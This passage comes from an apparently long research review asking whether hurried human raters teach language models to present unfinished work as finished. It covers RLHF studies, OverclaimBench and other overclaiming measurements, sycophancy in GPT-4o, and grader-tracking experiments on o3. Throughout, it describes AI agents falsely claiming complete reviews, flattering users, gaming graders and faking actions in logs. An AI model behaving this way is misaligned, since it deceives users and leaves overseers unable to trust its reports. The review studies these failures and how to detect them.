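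### Training against hurried raters

Unlike the researchers in the studies described so far, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained the models themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they measured raters' mistakes before and after that training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

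Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions, and ten computing or engineering students judged the programs. The raters always had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in outputs that raters approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
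| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. Low effort doesn't explain the raters' mistakes. They got $3 for a correct judgment of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes both before and after the models' training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

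The programming task provides some evidence about shallow checks. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. After training, the model produced wrong programs that passed all three to five tests raters wrote for them, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, but the rater approved it because it passed every test the rater had written.

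Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model could hardly have learned to answer correctly. During training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them against the story. When they reran the original set-up, the question-answering model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

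They then repaired one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain the decline in the original run, which could have depended on the older model or the prompt. They did not test these two separately because each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics cards.

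In their reanalysis, they did not repeat the human study, the experiment with the task-specific reward model, or the programming training. They found that a 384-token limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming data. The same limit applied to the programs, which may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read code. This problem is milder than the one with the stories, so the programming result is the least damaged of the three.

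According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors defended the limited information as part of their design, because human evaluation is limited in the same way. A person with a few minutes cannot check a long text either. The original authors also replied that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and they stood by their claim of unintended deception.

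This defence is stronger for the reward model than for the model in training. A reward model without the story resembles a rater who never opens it, which is the situation the low-effort hypothesis describes. But companies have no reason to train a model on questions they have made unanswerable, and a model given such questions gains nothing by trying to be right. The question-answering experiment shows what can happen when a model cannot work out the correct answer and nobody checks. It provides little evidence about ordinary training, in which a model can often earn a high score by being correct.

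The truncation does not affect one of the human results. Even before reinforcement learning, raters misjudged 41 to 43% of the question-answering items, although they had the whole story, three minutes and a financial incentive to be accurate. For a choice between two answers, that is only slightly better than chance. In the two-report model, if raters who check were right 58% of the time, the share who must check before report B wins would rise from 31% to 71%.

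### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

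The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

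OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was likely to miss the same flaws as the signal that had helped cause the problem.

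This is good evidence that users' quick reactions, once they enter the reward, can change a model that millions of people use. It is weaker evidence about low effort, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not said how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings. The model's fault was also agreeableness, and a user who enjoys being told he is right may press thumbs-up even after reading carefully. Finding a thumbs-up given to an unfinished code review would require checking the work, and there is no such case in the account.

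### How long paid raters get

Paid raters often have a deadline, unlike users, who rate for free and can take as long as they like. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes "average handling time", one of the most widely used measures in this industry. The client agrees a time for each type of task, which determines the workers' deadlines.

Contractors who assessed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to internal documents cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). The subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws, and the workers had no particular expertise in them. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a task in which the worker received a question, an AI answer and several sentences with their sources.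 The task came with a warning from Google that such answers may often misrepresent the evidence, which the worker could catch only by reading the sources.

More recent reporting gives a longer time limit. A Guardian article by Varsha Bansal, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater who started with 30 minutes per task. After six months, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves eleven for checking. That may be enough to look up a few facts, but not to review nine files of code.

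A Google spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* said that the ratings help measure how well systems are working but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would not enter the reward, but they could still mislead the company about which model is better. The reports rest on a handful of workers and leaked documents. They establish that some raters had little time, but they do not compare ratings made under short and long time limits.

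### Experiments that change time, pay or the work of checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied how much work it took to check an AI output. They paid raters to research single sentences from Gemini's answers online and decide whether they were accurate. In the main unassisted study, 475 people each checked about 25 sentences an hour, and their ratings matched a trusted label 75.1% of the time.

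Combining several raters' judgments helped less than one might hope. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, whereas a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if raters had made their mistakes independently. The raters evidently misjudged many of the same sentences, and adding more raters doesn't remove that kind of error. Those sentences may have looked convincing or just been hard to check.

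The researchers then varied the help raters got from an AI fact-checker. They focused on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, where the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Raters did better on these sentences when they saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but they relied on the AI too much when they also saw its verdicts and confidence. The benefit of the evidence faded as raters gained practice. Because the evidence saved raters the work of searching, the gain suggests that the effort of checking had lowered their accuracy. The AI may also have found sources that raters would have missed even with more effort. Raters judged each sentence on its own, so the experiment could not show whether easier checking made them less fond of tidy answers.

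Two experiments on related tasks changed people's time or incentives. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave some participants enough time and hurried the rest. Those with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. But even they averaged only 44% on trustworthiness when they worked without a language model, and 34% when they had one available throughout.

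In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants could accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem themselves, and some problems carried a bonus for solving. They relied on the AI in about 10% of the cases with a bonus and 45% of those without, but some of this difference was feigned effort. When the bonus was available regardless of how confident the AI was, it increased effort without improving the results, and some participants collected it by choosing to "solve" the problem and then submitting the AI's answer.

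None of these experiments asked raters to choose between a finished-looking wrong answer and an untidy right one. No published experiment appears to have done so while varying raters' time, pay or effort, so the claim that low effort makes people prefer finished-looking answers has not been tested directly. A direct test would include pairs where the tidy output is wrong and pairs where it is right, and would randomly assign raters to different time limits or pay. In the two-report model, when a rater stops going by appearance and starts checking, accuracy rises from 30% to 95% if the tidy output is wrong, but only from 70% to 95% if it is right. For a rater who had been guessing, accuracy rises from 50% to 95% on both kinds of pairs. If extra time or pay helped equally with both, low effort would be adding noise, and the case for a bias towards finished-looking answers would be much weaker.

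## How often models present unfinished work as finished, and the possible causes

The evidence about models' behaviour is much better than the evidence about raters' effort, because researchers can check a software agent's report against its log. Several groups did this in 2026 and found many reports like report A. Their studies measure how often agents overclaim, but none of them traces the behaviour to raters, and several other features of training could also produce it.

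### File reviews compared with the log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to the two code reviews. In its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent receives between 100 and 519 files, with instructions to write a one-page brief and report how it scoped its review. The five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five, which left 1,140 runs.

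Smyth and colleagues used a lenient rule for coverage. They counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line of text found in no other file; the filename alone didn't count. An agent that searched 40 files for the word "password" and got back one unique line from each would have touched all 40. Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

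An AI judge then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the untouched files, and in 19.6% it admitted that it hadn't reviewed everything. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of incomplete runs, "misleading". Only the explicit claims are strictly overclaims, because an omission does not contradict the log, but a reader would probably assume the review was complete in both cases.

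Models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. GPT-5.6-luna misled most often, at 96.2%. Limited context cannot explain these results, since every scenario fitted into every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The 100 files of the security audit filled only 3.5% of the smallest window.

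To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Before running any agent, they recorded every line needed to spot each defect. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it no longer did so after they repaired the file, and that no smaller set of files revealed the defect. In the main test, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not.

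| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and left the gap out of its report | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 76.8% |

In the bottom row, agents that admitted a gap found fewer defects than agents that lied about it, so a rater who only counted defects would on average prefer the agents that lied. The comparison is rough, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find.

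An agent can close prematurely even on a file it has read. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects. In one follow-up, a model was asked to approve a single faulty proof. When it approved the proof, it often restated the faulty step in corrected form without marking the change, then reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

The rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. In a separate experiment with six models, they either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies of a model that do part of the job. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports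 rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs, because the work was easier and more agents finished it.

### Reports from real work

*SWE-chat* is a dataset of coding sessions from open-source developers, with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 actions by agents. The sessions were not designed to expose agents' failures. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 of these sessions at random and took at most one work report from each. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

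Unfaithful claims are a broader category than overclaims. They include statements that are false according to the log and statements that go beyond the evidence in the log, which may turn out to be true. In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist". After a restart, the user got the same errors because the new routine was discarding every database instruction, since each block began with a comment. The agent had done real work but had no grounds for saying that it solved the problem.

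Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. The others included misreported observations, evidence that did not support the claim, and faulty technical explanations. The mix could differ among claims that nobody challenged. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a challenged claim.

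Counting only severe cases gives a much lower figure. Researchers used an AI judge to examine 8,600 coding sessions, some of them from the same dataset, and found severe overselling in 1.8%. They counted a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was blatant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into a live product. They excluded cases in which the agent had misread a real result.

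### Questions that lack an answer

In the medical test by Handler and colleagues, models could abstain from questions whose correct option was missing. The test measures only how readily a model commits to an answer, and it involves no log or long task. The same researchers also tried 861 open-ended health questions. The five models answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases when a question lacked necessary context and sounded harmless, but in only 5% to 36% when it lacked context and sounded urgent.

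An instruction to abstain when uncertain also lowered the average rate of answering the impossible exam questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the answerable questions, while Grok 3 lost more. So the models could often abstain but did not do so by default.

In other cases, a model had the relevant information and complied anyway. In one query, the user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan whether or not they were given the cautious instruction, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same notes. This looks more like compliance with the user than a failure to notice uncertainty.

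### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from the choice of denominator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 runs. In a typical "false success", an airline agent's closing message includes confirmation of a refund that the database has no record of. False successes made up 35.6% of failed runs but only 6.2% of all runs, because the agents usually completed the task.

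| What researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports in OverclaimBench | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Misleading reports in OverclaimBench | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Answers to medical exam questions with the right option removed | Altered questions | 53% to 82%, depending on the model and exam |
| Reports with an unfaithful claim | Reports from real coding sessions | 37.2% |
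| False success in customer service | Failed runs | 35.6% |
| False success in customer service | All runs | 6.2% |
| Severe overselling | Coding sessions | 1.8% |

The 37.2% and 1.8% figures are also based on different thresholds. Yang and colleagues count a report as failing if it contains even one unsupported sentence, so long reports have more chances to fail, while the 1.8% figure includes only serious misconduct. Both figures can therefore be accurate for similar sessions.

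The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. OverclaimBench uses tasks that agents tend to leave unfinished, whereas real sessions include many short jobs that an agent can finish easily. The rate may also depend on whether someone else can check the work. In the customer-service data, false success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that this check may suppress false success, but only the telecom tasks included it, so something else about them could be responsible.

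### What each cause predicts

Low-effort raters could produce all of these results, but so could other causes. The table gives a prediction for each possible cause that distinguishes it from the others.

| Possible cause | What happened in training | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low-effort raters | People approved finished-looking outputs without checking them | If careful and careless raters judge the same outputs, the careful ratings produce a model that overclaims less |
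| Weak automated graders | Programs or AI judges gave credit for surface signs of success | Overclaiming arises even without any human ratings, and repairing the grader reduces it |
| Tracking the grader | The model learned to work out what the grader rewards and to do that | Changing what the model has learned about the grader changes its behaviour, with no new rewards |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | A wrong answer scored no worse than an admission of uncertainty | Penalising wrong answers reduces overclaiming, even if the grader already recognised every wrong answer |
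| Short training tasks | The model rarely had to keep working for long | Agents stop after a typical amount of work, and longer training tasks move the stopping point |
| A goal that generalises wrongly | The model always did the work that it reported, so doing and claiming never came apart | Agents report honestly on tasks like those in training and overclaim on more laborious ones, although every grade was correct |

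These causes can act together. A company may use hurried raters for some tasks and weak AI judges for others, and also train on tasks that are too short.

### Raters and automated graders

There is little direct evidence that human raters cause models to present unfinished work as finished. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts to have AI agents do research on their own, describes agents that consistently reported success despite clear failures. The researchers believe this probably comes from RLHF, which they think rewards agreeable answers, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation, also found in their account, is that the agents judged their experiments from summary files written along the way and did not go back to the raw logs, so an error in a summary would carry over into the final report. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that raters may score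 a response lower for admitting a gap than for claiming to be complete, citing theory and experiments by Lang, Hosking, Wen and their co-authors. They did not test whether this pressure causes overclaiming, which they considered beyond the scope of their work.

Automated graders can reward unfinished work. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose work on real software issues passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers checked a subset of the work by hand and found none of it ready to merge. If developers had used those tests as the reward, they would have trained the agent to stop once the tests passed.

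AI judges can make the same mistake as a rater who goes by appearance. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones, using several prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Judges rated a run as more complete when it contained confident phrases, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple program trained on word frequencies in labelled examples scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

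The judges in that experiment, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old models. Yang and colleagues built a detector on the much newer GPT-6 Astra and gave it the agent's log and a list of common kinds of false claim. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when a one-line request replaced the list. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the newer model. AI can evidently grade reports well, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the graders used in training get the log and the instructions they would need.

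*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of agents that operate computers, describes a case in which a judge wrongly marked a task as successful. It trusted the agent's narration over the screen, where a command that the task required never appeared. Yang and colleagues describe a case from the training of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model meant to predict what a software tool would return. An AI judge scored the predictions, and the model learned to insert assurances of success into them, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

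In the Qwen example, a model learned to announce success while an AI judge was scoring it, which matches a prediction for automated graders. Human raters may still be a cause elsewhere, and an AI judge may even have learned to favor confident endings from human ratings in its own training. But the example means that a company could replace every careless rater with an AI judge and still have the problem. The effect also depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-4 judge preferred persuasive text with no relevant content in less than 1% of comparisons.

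### Models that track the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. This is hard to observe directly because, if the grader rewards honesty, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows its developers' wishes.

The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They took copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in its training, and trained each further on invented documents. One version of the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest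 with a supervisor.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew as training went on. A copy from late in training might be more suggestible in general, so the researchers also ran coding tests in which the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. Across 14 tests, the model's responsiveness to these parties stayed roughly flat while its responsiveness to the grader rose. This supports the idea that training made the grader in particular more important to the model. In another experiment, they compared an open model with a version trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary version shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average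 of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the result may not carry over to the models people use. The documents also made honesty more prominent overall, which may explain why both versions lowered the early copy's rate of broken promises well below its starting point. Still, the experiment directly tests the prediction that distinguishes this cause from the others, because the invented documents changed what the model had learned about the grader without any new rewards.

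Low-effort raters could be the reason a model adjusts its reports to its grader. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader, but they did not establish where such information normally comes from. A model could overclaim because it had learned from thousands of ratings that nobody opens the log, and it might still report honestly to anyone it expected to check. Showing graders the log may not be enough to deal with such a model. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that expected the scorer to read their logs tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked actions.

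### Scoring that rewards guessing

A grader can encourage premature closure even if it never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* notes that, according to the company's research on hallucinations, some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. The arithmetic is the same as in a school exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average and a blank never earns more. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

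$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and a penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%. For code reviews, the penalty would have to be much larger. At the earlier bug rate of 1% per file, the nine files skipped in report A are all free of bugs about 91% of the time. If admitting that files were skipped earns nothing, it would be the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong "no problems found" were more than ten times the reward for a right one.

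The exam results of Handler and colleagues fit this explanation loosely. The models guessed even though there was no rater to impress, but the researchers did not examine how the models had been trained. The explanation also covers only part of report A. "No problems found" can be a guess, because it is uncertain whether the unread files contain a bug. But there is a record of which files the agent opened, so scoring that rewards guessing gives it no reason to claim that it read all 40, unless a grader also gives credit for that claim without checking it.

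### Short tasks and goals that generalise wrongly

An agent trained on tasks that take a dozen steps may stop after a dozen steps on a task that needs a hundred. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they could have continued, and others in which agents left much of their tool-use allowance unused. This would explain nine unopened files. It does not explain the false report, because an agent that stops early can still say where it stopped, as agents did in almost a fifth of the incomplete OverclaimBench runs. If short training tasks were the whole explanation, training on longer ones should reduce unfinished work without changing how honest the remaining reports are.

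The other possibility is that training taught the wrong goal without any error in grading. In a well-known example that Højmark and colleagues mention, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the right, which earned the same reward during training. Similarly, if reviews in training were always short enough to finish, "do the whole review" and "report that the whole review is done" would have earned identical rewards. An agent that had learned only the second goal would show no fault until it had to review a folder with hundreds of files.

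If this theory is right, raters' effort is irrelevant, since even a rater who checked everything would have found nothing wrong. Smyth and colleagues had difficulty producing the behaviour with simpler folders, which is consistent with this theory. But the other explanations also predict more overclaiming when honest work becomes laborious, because a false claim takes the same effort however long the task is. Distinguishing between the explanations would require access to the training data, to see whether training included unfinished work and how graders scored it.

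### Greenblatt's argument about apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt gives the fullest argument that training rewards looking successful. His April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws on months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a failed attempt would be easier to notice than an omission. Its reports often contained long lists of completed items and neat check marks.

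In one case, Greenblatt asked the model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The report described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

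This readiness to admit the truth is central to Greenblatt's argument, because a model that can answer accurately as soon as someone asks had access to the information when it wrote the misleading report. He infers that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded outputs that looked good, and he calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". He expects that the cause is a jumble of habits that scored well in training, not a coherent plan to deceive. He blames how these tasks are graded but does not single out human raters.

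Greenblatt raises several objections to his own argument. The evidence is one person's experience, and he uses AI for unusually difficult work with little supervision. Some failures may reflect limited ability, such as when a model relaxes a requirement because it has not understood it. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, which could be a habit from training in which long runs were cut off or penalised. If so, the cause would be short-task training. The small security audit in OverclaimBench shows that agents also leave files unread when they have plenty of context left, although they might have acquired the habit under tighter limits.

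Greenblatt sees these problems mostly on harder tasks, but Advani found that false success was more common on easier ones, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Advani studied tasks whose outcome a program can check, and Greenblatt's claim is mainly about tasks where that isn't possible. And according to Smyth and colleagues, METR found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks.

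Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost eliminated, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus. He expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks that even experts struggle to judge. If he is right, overclaiming should become rare first where work is easy to check, as the low-effort hypothesis also predicts.

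### OpenAI's explanation of o3's false claims

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task", in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI*. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. This explanation is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess because OpenAI could inspect the training process. It supports the general idea that rewarding the appearance of success produces overclaims, but it doesn't establish that human raters were responsible, since a careless rater and a weak automated grader would produce the same behavior.

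OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists pretending to have completed a task among the most common failures of the models then in use. The remedy was to train on impossible tasks, such as those missing a necessary tool, and to reward the model for admitting failure. OpenAI states that GPT-5 had learned to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or poorly specified, but that the fix was imperfect. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against deception. In realistic chat conversations, this lowered the rate of deception, which included false claims to have fixed a user's code, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

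The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after the remedy but still overclaimed. They claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled in 93.6% of them. Smyth and colleagues take this as a sign that a narrow correction won't solve the problem. But without results for o3 on the same tasks, it's unclear from these figures how much the remedy helped.

The reviews in OverclaimBench can also be completed, unlike the tasks OpenAI used for the remedy. A missing tool produces an error that a model can learn to report. An agent that stops at the 31st of 40 files gets no such error, so a model could learn to report every missing tool and still write "Review complete" after an unfinished review.

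## Finding out which raters check

A company cannot learn which of its raters check by asking them. In *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009), people who had skipped the instructions rated their own motivation at an average of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and those who had read them averaged 5.6. Survey researchers therefore prefer tests that a person can fail. The simplest tests mostly catch people who barely read. To catch a rater who reads both reports and picks the tidier one, the company needs pairs of reports for which it already knows the right choice.

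### Speed and runs of identical answers

Rating software can record response times automatically. According to *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality* (2017), survey answers become much less consistent when people take under a second per question. For raters, a sensible minimum is the time it takes to read both outputs. Two reports with 200 words between them take about 50 seconds to read, so a rater who picks one after five seconds can't have read them.

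Above that minimum, speed is a weak guide to which raters check. In one experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues, people who skipped the instructions finished in 153 seconds on average, and people who read them took 191. If the times follow a bell curve, the reported statistics imply that a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about a third of each group. A speed test catches a strong satisficer who rushes, but it misses a weak satisficer who reads both reports at a normal pace and never opens the log. It can also wrongly flag an expert who works fast.

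Runs of identical answers are just as easy to find. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, looked for students who gave the same answer to every question in a block of at least five, rushed, skipped questions or quit early. They found at least one of these signs in 61% of 20,952 students in Lithuania and in 81% of 755 at an American university, although skipping a single question was enough to count. Of the Lithuanian students with any sign, the quarter with the most signs reported the highest possible grade average 76% of the time, compared with 2.4% for students with no signs. Because those answers were concentrated on one option, they would have biased the results as well as adding noise.

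Honest raters can also give identical answers. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, show that better survey questions can make identical answers more common, and call it a logical fallacy to remove people on this evidence alone. With preference pairs, the equivalent is a rater who always chooses the left-hand report. Even if the company shuffles positions, a careful rater has about a 38% chance of choosing the left-hand report ten times in a row at some point in 1,000 pairs. A run of 20 is a safer threshold, because the chance of one is about one in 2,000. Neither threshold can distinguish a careful rater from one who chooses by tossing a coin.

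### Attention checks

An instructed-response item includes an instruction to give a particular answer, such as "choose 'strongly disagree' here". Kung et al. (2018) say these items are very successful at screening careless people out of surveys. In an instructional manipulation check, the instruction is harder to spot. Oppenheimer and colleagues' version looks like an ordinary question about sports with a list of options, but the text above it includes an instruction to ignore the options and click on the title.

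The failure rate depends heavily on who takes the check. When the check was given on paper, 17.5% of Stanford students with an interest in psychology failed, compared with 28.7% of a less motivated group. Supervision brought the rate down to 14.0% in another group without an interest in psychology. In a later experiment at New York University, 46% failed.

People who failed also missed details elsewhere. The New York participants stated the most they would pay for a cold soda to drink on the beach, bought from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. Those who had passed offered $2.05 for the store's soda and $3.04 for the resort's. Among those who had failed, the difference was not significant, and their widely varying offers added enough noise to hide the effect in the full sample.

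Both kinds of check test only whether people read instructions, so a rater can pass them without verifying anything in an output. Easy comparisons, such as the mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues used, have the same weakness.

### Repeated pairs and swapped positions

In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They advise 15 to 20 repeats per rater for a reliable individual score. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

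The company can also swap the positions of the two reports the second time it shows them. A rater who always clicks on the left will then contradict herself every time. Surveys use a similar method, but they usually show each order to a different group. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) used this method in six waves of a German online panel, reported in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*. In the first wave, 78% of people held the state responsible for providing housing when that option came first, and 50% did when it came last. The gap was between 14 and 28 percentage points in every wave. The gap was much smaller on a question about trusting other people, and it was statistically significant in only one wave.

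Other experiments in the panel measured two more shortcuts, agreeing with statements regardless of their content and choosing "don't know". Satisficing appeared in all six waves, with no clear rise or fall. Education didn't predict it, and neither did a short reasoning test or a measure of motivation. This conflicts with Krosnick's theory and suggests a company can't rely on hiring well-educated raters or on testing them once at the start. But comparing groups shows only how common satisficing is, so to find out which raters do it, the company has to show each rater both orders.

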